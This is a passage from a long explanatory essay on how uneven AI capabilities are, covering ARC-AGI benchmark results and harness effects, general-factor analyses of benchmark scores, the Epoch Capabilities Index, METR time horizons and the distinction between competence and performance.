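For years AI made little progress. The winning program in the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. It had trained on the public examples, but Chollet still saw in it an ability "never seen before in the GPT-family models" to adapt to new tasks (quoted in Willison, 2024).

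He therefore accepted that the systems had gained something they had lacked. He attributed this to test-time adaptation, in which a model works on the problem in front of it instead of only retrieving patterns from training. He did not think bigger models alone would have achieved it. Chollet (2025) said in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining had stopped producing real gains in generalisation.

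ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but required solvers to combine several rules, so each puzzle took people about five minutes. At its medium setting, o3 scored around 3%, and the best entry in that year's public contest scored 24%. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

The foundation suspects that practice accounts for part of these scores. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. Few of the hidden puzzles are then really new to the model. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* quotes Gemini 3's reasoning on a puzzle. The grid contained only plain numbers and the instructions did not mention ARC or colours, yet the model wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is ARC's colour code. This shows that Gemini 3 had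 seen ARC material, but not how much practice raised its scores.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a square. The player gets no instructions on what the keys do or how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". The games are turn-based, so fast reflexes don't help. The first level teaches the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

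The score depends on how few actions the player takes. For each level, the foundation finds the typical number of actions among people who completed it. The model's score for that level is then

(human actions / model's actions)²,

with a cap slightly above 100%. A model that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and at five times as many the run stops. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so a model that matched people on the first level of every such game and got no further would score 6.7%. At launch, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. They were mostly failing at the tutorial.

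The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. Games that fewer than two people finished went back to the designers. On the easier public set, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%.

Some early evidence did look like a missing ability. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored under 1%. After studying 160 of their runs, the foundation attributed the scores to three systematic patterns of error (The Decoder, *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*). On 9 July, GPT-5.6 Sol set a record of 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.2% two weeks later.

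OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 2 September. ARC Prize tested it with two kinds of harness, the software around a model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves. With the second harness and its highest reasoning setting, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

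Many news reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the two scores come from different harnesses. With the standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks, which is still a very large gain for that time.

The comparison with people also needs some care. Only actions count, so a model can reason at length about a move without lowering its score. The human testers earned $5 for each game they solved and nothing extra for using few actions, so it made sense for them to save time by pressing a key to see what happened. But the human median leaves out everyone who never finished the level, which makes it harder to beat.

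Astra wrote down each game's rules and objects in an algebraic shorthand it had made up. One note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote a program to find its way through a maze. It then added programs to fight guards, predict where patrols would move, and check its predictions against the screen.

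This resembles an approach Chollet had already proposed for AI. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* describes his plan for a system that builds solutions out of existing tools, as a programmer does, and adds each new idea to a growing library. He founded a laboratory, NDEA, to build it. Astra did not use his design, and it wrote its tools for one game at a time.

The later models repeated the result. ARC Prize's table for November lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) covers the foundation's contest results of 4 December. Entrants must publish their code and run it without internet access, which rules out commercial models (ARC Prize, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%, and three other teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won the harder ARC-AGI-3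 track with 72.56%, and nobody claimed its grand prize.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Time people need | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 8 minutes (median, when successful) |
| Early score by a leading model | 0% (GPT-3) | about 3% (o3) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

### Lost notes or extra help?

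A 37-point gap between two runs of the same model can be interpreted in two opposite ways. The standard harness may have taken away something the model needed and any person would have had, or the other harness may have given the model help that a general learner should not need.

OpenAI had made the first argument in July about GPT-5.6 Sol. Its models reason privately before each reply, and in ChatGPT they can look back at this reasoning later. The standard harness deleted it after every move. The model could see its past moves and the short notes it had made with them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 squares, so even at one character per square the record could hold only about 42 boards, and a single level can take 50 moves.

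OpenAI then turned on two settings from its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much. That was higher than Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the comparison was not fair because the foundation had tested Opus on its harder private games.

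In his response, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or that contain knowledge of its format. He considered general settings fair if the company did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to all its customers. He accepted that this makes comparisons between companies less equal, and asked only that everyone report the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both scores.

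Its early tests show why he makes that distinction. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while looking at three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Their harness included a strategy that suited only some games. Astra's second harness contained no strategy, and the model's score rose to nearly 100% across the half of the private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

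The extra points seem to come much more from recovered memory than from outside help. People playing these games, including ARC Prize's testers, remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the 99.9% is the fairer figure to compare with human scores. Even the 62.7% is above the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average tester, and Astra scored it on harder games.

The foundation still thinks that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, since the model may write down anything for its next turn. That is a reasonable test, but it measures note-taking. It resembles Patel's saxophone lesson, in which each student starts from written instructions alone. Patel thought this could not work for a saxophone, but it works fairly well for these games, and some models are much better at it than others.

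| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

(ARC Prize's table doesn't label the harness for Fable's 97.7%, but since the standard one gave 81.2%, it was presumably the other.)

One of ARC Prize's results complicates OpenAI's explanation. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% in the other. If that setting leaves no private reasoning to preserve, most of the difference must come from keeping a better record of past moves. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize has published scores with only one of the two settings turned on. The prize for the best paper in the 2026 contest also went to a memory method, which gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done and lets it search that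 record with code.

### What a perfect score leaves open

ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to show that AI could not explore an unfamiliar world, work out its rules and goal, and plan a solution as efficiently as an ordinary person. Models can now do this in small games with fixed rules. The ARC Prize Foundation had also expected models to need many more actions than people even when they won. It says this was wrong, and that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

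Marcus's and Mitchell's worry about superficial rules is also somewhat less convincing than it was. A rule that happens to fit the first level of a game will usually fail by the fifth, which combines several mechanisms. A model that finishes every level in fewer moves than most people has probably understood the rules in some useful sense. Mitchell's method would still be worth applying to Astra's notes, where Astra writes out its rules.

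The scores are a much weaker measure of how much data the models needed beforehand. Chollet's formula divides by all of a system's experience, whereas ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions in the current game. A model could practise on a million similar games beforehand and still get full marks. The foundation made its private games unlike the public ones to limit this, but it can't see everything a company trains on.

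Even without special practice, AI models get far more ordinary experience than people do. A child hears less than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 model (2024) on 15 trillion tokens, which is more than 100,000 times as many words. Sutskever's claim is about this difference, and the ARC results don't contradict it. Counting what people inherit from evolution as experience would do little to narrow the difference, because by Erdil's estimate in the third section, the genome has room for only a tiny fraction of what a brain knows.

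A few researchers use the older puzzles to study this directly. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions another small model trained from scratch, with 76 million adjustable numbers, that reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. These systems have far less data than a language model but also do far worse. Unlike any human test-taker, they also have the disadvantage of never having seen an object before the first puzzle.

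Case and Danger's program, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, uses no neural network. It searches for the shortest set of instructions that reproduces a puzzle's examples, helped by built-in detectors for the kinds of pattern people notice. It scored 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of a few thousandths of a cent per puzzle. The detectors count as built-in knowledge in Chollet's formula, so the score isn't evidence of great intelligence, but it shows that a narrow system can earn some points on a test of general learning.

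Learning takes money as well as data. Across the 55 games ARC Prize used for Astra, the standard run cost an average of about $475 a game and the better run about $340. A human tester cost about $13 a game, plus $5 for a win.

The results don't rule out Patel's candidate either, at least in its original form. The better harness keeps a model's memory through one game, but what Astra learns there does not change the model or carry over to the next game. Six months in a job would be a much longer test. The games hardly tested LeCun's candidate. Astra evidently builds a working model of each game's world, so it is no longer plausible that these systems cannot predict what their actions will do. But a game world made of coloured squares, where the same move always has the same effect, has little in common with a physical setting such as a sink full of greasy pans.

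### Have the critics moved the goalposts?

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3 had beaten ARC-AGI-1 and announced its successor, ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize is now working on ARC-AGI-4. If a new test follows every one that AI beats, a sceptic may fairly ask whether any result could change the critics' minds.

The foundation has a good answer to part of this charge. The ARC-AGI-3 paper stated in advance that beating the test meant matching people's efficiency on private games the system had never seen. When Astra did so on half of the private games, the foundation called it a "material milestone" and withdrew its prediction about efficiency. It had also said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It relaxed only one rule, about harnesses, and that change helped the models.

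Chollet also wrote in December 2024 that general AI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That could happen, so his position is falsifiable. It hasn't happened yet, since models still do badly at following a rope through a tangle. But that failure concerns vision and doesn't support Chollet's claim that the missing ability is efficient learning.

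The charge is stronger against the argument people make from each new test. The designers keep only tasks that people can do and current AI can't, so AI is guaranteed to score low at launch. A low score shows that a weakness exists, but not that one missing ability explains it. How long the weakness lasts is better evidence. The first score above 85% came about five years after release for ARC-AGI-1, at most fifteen months after for ARC-AGI-2, and just over five months after for ARC-AGI-3.

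If a general ability is missing, test scores should stay low until someone has a new idea that supplies it. ARC-AGI-1 fits this fairly well, because bigger models hardly helped for years before reasoning models beat it. In its review of the 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) said that AGI still needed new ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets" on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't make clear whether any of these involved a new idea. If none did, then ARC-AGI-3 was testing something that ordinary progress could supply, and the missing-ability view has lost its best example.

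Chollet's critics would have a better case if he still concluded that models lack a general ability but changed which ability he meant. The claim that models cannot learn new games efficiently was clear, and it is now false. No number of perfect scores could disprove the claim that models still lack something.

ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, comes close to such a change. Faisal reports that it will test for an "invention gap" in the ability to come up with genuinely new ideas. The organisers contrast this with solving problems that someone has already stated precisely, as Levent Alpöge and Claude did when they proved the Riemann hypothesis. Invention may well be worth measuring next, but most people have never had a new idea in mathematics, so a model that fails such a test will not be failing at something easy.

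## Does the profile even out as models improve?

Models went from under 1% to almost 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in six months, so even a severe weakness can disappear quickly. But a model's profile still becomes more uneven if its strong areas improve faster than its weak ones. By late 2026, models were getting better at nearly every kind of task researchers track, but it is much less clear that their weak areas are catching up.

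### Three meanings of "less jagged"

People who expect jaggedness to fade may mean that a model's lowest scores are rising, that the gap between its highest and lowest scores is shrinking, or that its lowest scores will pass the human level. The invented scores below show why these claims should be kept separate. As in the jaggedness index, 0 is the human average and each unit is one standard deviation of human scores.

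| | Earlier model | Later model A | Later model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Programming | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Reading pictures | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Highest minus lowest | 3 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

Model A beats the average person at everything, including reading pictures, where the earlier model was weak. Yet the spread of its scores is almost double the earlier model's, because its mathematics improved even more than its picture reading. Model B has a slightly more even profile than the earlier model, but it still reads pictures worse than the average person. A model's lowest score matters most when deciding whether to hand it a whole job, while the spread matters more when using its success at one task to guess how it will do at another.

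Whether the spread in real scores is shrinking can also depend on the units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a small gain in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. Suppose a model goes from 90% to 99% on a mathematics test and from 30% to 60% on a picture test. The gap falls from 60 percentage points to 39. But if we measure right answers per wrong answer, mathematics goes from 9 to 99 and pictures from 0.43 to 1.5, so the ratio between them grows from 21 to 66. Percentages tend to make profiles look more even over time because a model already near 100% on a test has almost no room to improve its score.

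### Finding a general factor

If models' abilities rise together, their weak areas should at least improve as the models improve overall. Researchers check this by looking for a general factor like the one psychologists find in people's test results. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not the number of things someone can do. He applies the idea to AI by treating 39 models as the test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests.

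The usual method is principal component analysis, which starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. A program then finds the weights, one per benchmark, that make the weighted total of the scores vary most from model to model. This total is the first component. If all the weights are positive, models with a high total tend to do well on everything, and researchers interpret the component as general capability. Each later component captures as much as possible of the variation that remains.

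How much the first component explains depends on how closely the benchmarks agree. If there are *N* benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation *r*, its share of the variation is

*r* + (1 − *r*) / *N*.

With ten unrelated benchmarks, the share is only 10%. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 55%, and with perfect correlation it is 100%.

Early studies disagreed about how many factors there were. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The same year, David Ilić found a single factor that explained 85% of the variation among more than a thousand models. Ilić and Gilles Gignac also found a general factor in 2024, but asked whether it reflected intelligence or only achievement, as a school exam score might.

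Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) used a wider range of benchmarks. Its first component explained about half of the variation in scores, and no single benchmark dominated that component. GPQA Diamond, a test of very hard science questions, and SimpleBench, the test of everyday reasoning described earlier, had similar weights (0.30 and 0.27). So models that were better at hard science were usually also better at questions designed to be easy for people.

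The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tests of using computers and completing long tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, which is why the article calls it "Claudiness". GPT-5 scored lowest. The pattern matched Anthropic's focus at the time on programming agents.

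Epoch AI considers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but weak areas would improve automatically in the deep world, while in the contingent world they would improve only if someone invested in them.

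Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on programming agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI thinks the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data are stronger evidence. A better test would be a benchmark of an unusual skill that no developer had trained for. If scores on it still followed general capability, that would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual for a model.

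Epoch AI also estimated some of the scores, because few models had been tested on every benchmark. It based each estimate on the scores of the five most similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

### Weaknesses that every model shares

A strong general factor shows that models differ from one another mainly in overall ability, but not that any of them has a human profile. The invented scores below illustrate the difference.

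| | Mathematics | Reading clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 10 |
| Model B | 70 | 20 |
| Model C | 90 | 30 |
| Typical person | 40 | 90 |

Across the three models, scores on the two tests correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all of the variation. But every model is better than the typical person at mathematics and far worse at reading clocks, and the models become less like people as they improve. Model A is 10 points ahead in mathematics and 80 behind in reading clocks, a difference of 90. For model C the difference is 110.

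This happens because a correlation depends only on how far each model is above or below the average model. A weakness that all models share lowers that average too, so it doesn't affect the correlation. A general ability that all models lack wouldn't affect it either, so a strong general factor among models is not evidence against the missing-ability view.

Comparing models from different years also strengthens the factor. Among schoolchildren of all ages, height correlates with vocabulary because older children are taller and know more words. Epoch AI warns of a similar effect in its own figures, which show a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. Results for METR's time horizon run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test. The correlations might be much lower among models released within a few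 months of one another. Even so, benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlated at 0.68, not far below the 0.79 for those in the same category.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI turns the general factor into a running score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which used 41 benchmarks by June 2026. A model does not have to be tested on all of them, because the index links benchmarks through models tested on more than one. If one model has been tested on benchmarks 1 and 2, and another on benchmarks 2 and 3, their results on benchmark 2 help put all three benchmarks on the same scale.

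The index assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The numbers have no natural zero, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

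Separate scores for mathematics and software show part of a model's profile. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. The mathematics score means that Astra does as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch AI would expect from a model with an overall score of 170. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall but 167 in software.

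The six-point gap between Astra's two subjects is modest. According to Epoch AI, the best overall score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. At the faster rate, six points is about five months of progress.

Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, so new results can change old scores. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by October, Astra's overall score was 169 and Fable 5.1's was 166. In a later issue, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. That was above the trend since 2024, though they caution that it is a single data point.

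These scores compare models only with other models, so they can't show whether profiles are becoming more human. If Epoch AI added a clock-reading score and every model read clocks badly, a typical model with an overall score of 166 would still get about 166 for clocks.

### The effect of choosing benchmarks

Even the order of the leading models depends on which benchmarks go into an index. Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 in Lee's overall scores, but three points behind on the software benchmarks alone. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, reported a comparison in which the two models scored the same and Astra cost about 40% less per task.

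For *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) chose 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, finance and law. They deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite being weak at software engineering. The choice of fields makes sense for tracking where AI is most valuable, but the test is a poor guide to whether profiles are evening out because it excludes many fields where models might lag.

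Most benchmarks probably lean somewhat toward tasks that models do well, since they stick to work that is easy to score. Humanity's Last Exam and others built from models' failures lean toward tasks that models do badly. An index built on these benchmarks could become smoother or more jagged over the years just because test builders' interests changed.

### Different rates of progress

METR's time horizons avoid some of these problems by measuring every kind of task by how long it takes humans. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used existing results from nine benchmarks to compare progress in software with progress elsewhere.

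| Kind of task | Time horizon in early 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and competition mathematics | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's system) | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

Progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any of these areas, but a weaker area doesn't catch up with a stronger one if both grow at the same rate. If the horizon is 100 minutes for software and 2 minutes for computer use, and both double every four months, then two years later they are 6,400 minutes and 128 minutes. Computer use is then slightly ahead of where software began, but the software horizon is still 50 times longer, and the gap has grown from 98 minutes to 6,272.

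Driving is falling further behind software. It improves at 0.6 doublings a year, compared with three for software, so the ratio between the two grows about fivefold every year. The driving figure covers only Tesla's system, whose progress may not be typical of driverless cars. Driving also involves hardware and safety limits that a mathematics contest doesn't.

OSWorld was METR's only visual benchmark of computer use, and its designers traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Better clicking might have produced a sudden jump in performance if this were the only problem, but models also had short time horizons on WebArena, where they could read the structure of a web page as text. METR did not know whether such lagging areas would catch up or stagnate.

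Models have continued to improve at computer use. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in September 2026, taking about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Some of these tasks take a skilled person more than two hours, so a model that could handle only two minutes of work would have scored very low. Nobody has converted the new scores into a time horizon, though, and models have also improved at software tasks. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's software horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Ranges this wide make it hard to tell whether one area is catching up with another.

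For some tasks, the time people need is the wrong measure of difficulty for AI. METR found that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a "horizon" of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which mostly shows that longer videos aren't much harder. METR's current summary, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still describes AI as jagged relative to people. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

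### Why the unevenness might last

Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, argued in October 2025 that AI may keep improving and still be bad at important things. One of her reasons is the difference, described in the section on training, between work that a program can check and work that it can't. Her other reasons have more to do with the conditions in which work is done.

A programmer can give a model an entire codebase as text, but much of the information people need at work isn't written down in one place. Toner describes a colleague who manages research grants. She has to use several clumsy university websites, work out which guidance is out of date, and know who to ask for an exception and whether to phone or email them. A model built to do this at Georgetown would probably have to learn much of it again at another university.

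Some settings also involve people who want the AI to fail. A scientist using a model for research doesn't have to worry about this, but a company whose model deals with the public does, and so does an army. The same model could therefore be ready for one job and unsafe in another that requires the same skills.

Physical experience matters even in work that looks purely mental. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds parts for his own instruments. An experienced colleague could advise him remotely by video call, but would be drawing on decades of work with real equipment.

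Toner thinks AI could stay jagged for a long time and still eventually surpass people at most or all things. She compares the transition to mixing hot and cold fluids, which will end up at the same temperature but can have hot and cold swirls for a long time before then.

Much of this argument concerns how useful a model is in a particular place, not its underlying abilities. A brilliant new employee wouldn't know whom to phone at Georgetown either. METR draws a similar distinction by comparing its time horizons to the work of a new hire or remote contractor who knows little about the organisation. Even if a model's benchmark profile became perfectly smooth, its usefulness could still vary greatly between jobs.

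### Why it might fade

Toner also describes the opposing view. Some people expect "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can do everything a remote employee can, so employers won't have to work around gaps in their abilities. Others expect AI to take over AI research and then fix its own remaining weaknesses.

If AI makes research much cheaper, developers could afford to repair gaps that are too minor to bother with today. Evidence from small models that training in one area often helps in others also suggests that the profile could even out. But cheaper research would also improve what models already do well, where progress is easiest to measure. Automated research could therefore bring every weak area above the human level without making the profile more even.

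Models can improve quickly at tasks they were recently bad at, such as playing the video game Slay the Spire. Players build a deck of cards over a long series of fights, so a model has to plan ahead and keep clicking the right things on the screen. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98%.

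At the hardest difficulty, however, Astra won 17% of games and GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. The game is almost ten years old, so the models' training data includes a great deal about it. But Astra also won 35% of games at the hardest level of the 2026 sequel, where top players win about 95%, so knowledge of the old game can't explain all of the models' success. The sequel's hardest level is easier than the original's. Whether the models have passed "the human level" depends on which humans we mean, since an ordinary player would be happy to win at the basic difficulty.

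### "Jagged AGI"

In April 2025, Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, applied the phrase "Jagged AGI" to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He considered them superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable that people often needed expertise to find out where they could trust them.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) thinks the jaggedness of Claude Fable 5.2 "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He considers the model "almost" AGI, which he defines here as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer. This definition leaves out physical work and dealing with people, and he notes that using a computer is only one part of most jobs.

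One of his tests was to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. He knew of no public instructions for doing this. Fable read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use its lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six playable games on the first try.

Mollick also asked Fable to recreate a famously demanding literature course, with 6,000 pages of reading, that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable built a website covering 35 major works, and neither Mollick nor the other AI models he used to check it found any major errors. But the first version was a joyless series of web pages with tests. When he asked for something beautiful, Fable produced a childish game about ringing bells. It also explained the rhythm and wording of poems confidently without taking into account what Auden had said about them. Fable didn't identify any of these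 problems itself, though it fixed each one within minutes of being told about it.

Mollick isn't sure whether these were failures of the model, differences in taste or the result of his own vague instructions. He also chose the tasks himself and stopped the most ambitious one early. Fable designed a business that would have impressed him coming from a team of MBA students, but he never let it run the business. Fable 5.2 still made simple errors on Humanity's First Exam. A user who tries a model on several large projects may never come across the kind of picture question it gets wrong.

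Epoch AI's tests of its own office work support his account of where the gaps now are. Mantell and Stewart describe how six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. Each model had its own workspace and one attempt without help. The best ones did well at programming and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. The models had about as much context as a new employee would get, so missing context can't fully explain the difference. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, which is a much higher bar than the average person's work.

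A newer model can be worse than an older one at matters of taste. On a test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra produced better analysis than GPT-5.6 Sol but worse presentation.

Mollick ends his post by wondering, "a bit anxiously", how long this phase will last (quoted in Downes, 2026). That may depend partly on how soon models learn to notice their own mistakes. Fable could already repair the literature course in minutes, so a model that recognised when it had made a dull website might need far less human help.

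## What does an easy failure say about when general AI will arrive?

A single failure at something a child can do doesn't show that general AI is far off, though people often conclude that it does. The conclusion follows only if the model lacks the ability the task needs and developers won't be able to supply it soon. But a model can have an ability and fail to show it, and the rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 is a reason to doubt that developers will take long to supply a missing ability.

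### Having an ability and showing it

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows or can do, from performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction for language in 1965, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies it to AI. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a mistake despite knowing the correct form, but an English speaker who can't follow Mandarin lacks the knowledge. A single mistake doesn't show whether a system lacks competence or failed to use it.

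Psychologists change the test to find out whether a baby fails for lack of knowledge or for some other reason. Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall. But when babies only had to watch a puppet show, they looked longer at objects floating in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface. Apparently they do expect things to fall, and drop their toys because they can't control their hands well.

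A fairer test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't make the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned its grammar, so his vocal tract can't have been the only obstacle.

Firestone describes a similar case in machines. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine did little or no better than chance. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not clearly above chance after a million. The pictures were simple, there were only two possible answers, and even ducklings can learn similar tasks, so it is hard to blame the networks' failure on the test.

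A language model can fail a test even when it has the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure always shows a lack of competence. They point out that a test may also require abilities other than the one it is meant to measure. When researchers prompted models to choose the better sentence from "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", the models often did worse than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. In those cases, the prompted answers understated the models' grammatical ability.

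A model may also have too little computing time. One experimental model was asked why someone making lamps from glow sticks needed larger jars. After a few rounds of internal processing, it answered that the jars were too big, but after more rounds it correctly answered that the glow sticks were. In other cases, one process inside a model interferes with another. Small networks trained on a type of arithmetic had already learned a method that worked for any sum, but they kept getting new sums wrong until they lost the answers they had memorised earlier. Something similar may happen when a large model gives the well-known answer to an altered riddle.

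Tests sometimes give people help that models don't get. In one study, people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in long, nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. Given a few worked examples, models did as well as people or better.

Such explanations can become excuses. Mitchell and a colleague found that models got worse at analogies between strings of letters when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Other researchers replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, a separate skill that models are bad at without tools. Researchers can settle this by removing the supposed obstacle, for example by letting the model run a program that counts, and testing again. If they excuse failures without doing so, no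 result could show that a model lacks an ability.

Two earlier results illustrate the difference. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserved its reasoning, so it already had the ability. Giving models more time to reason barely helped them follow a rope through a tangle, so lack of time was not the main obstacle. The main obstacle could still be the way models convert pictures into tokens.

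### Illusions, and a bat and a ball

People fail easy tasks too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. The lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them.

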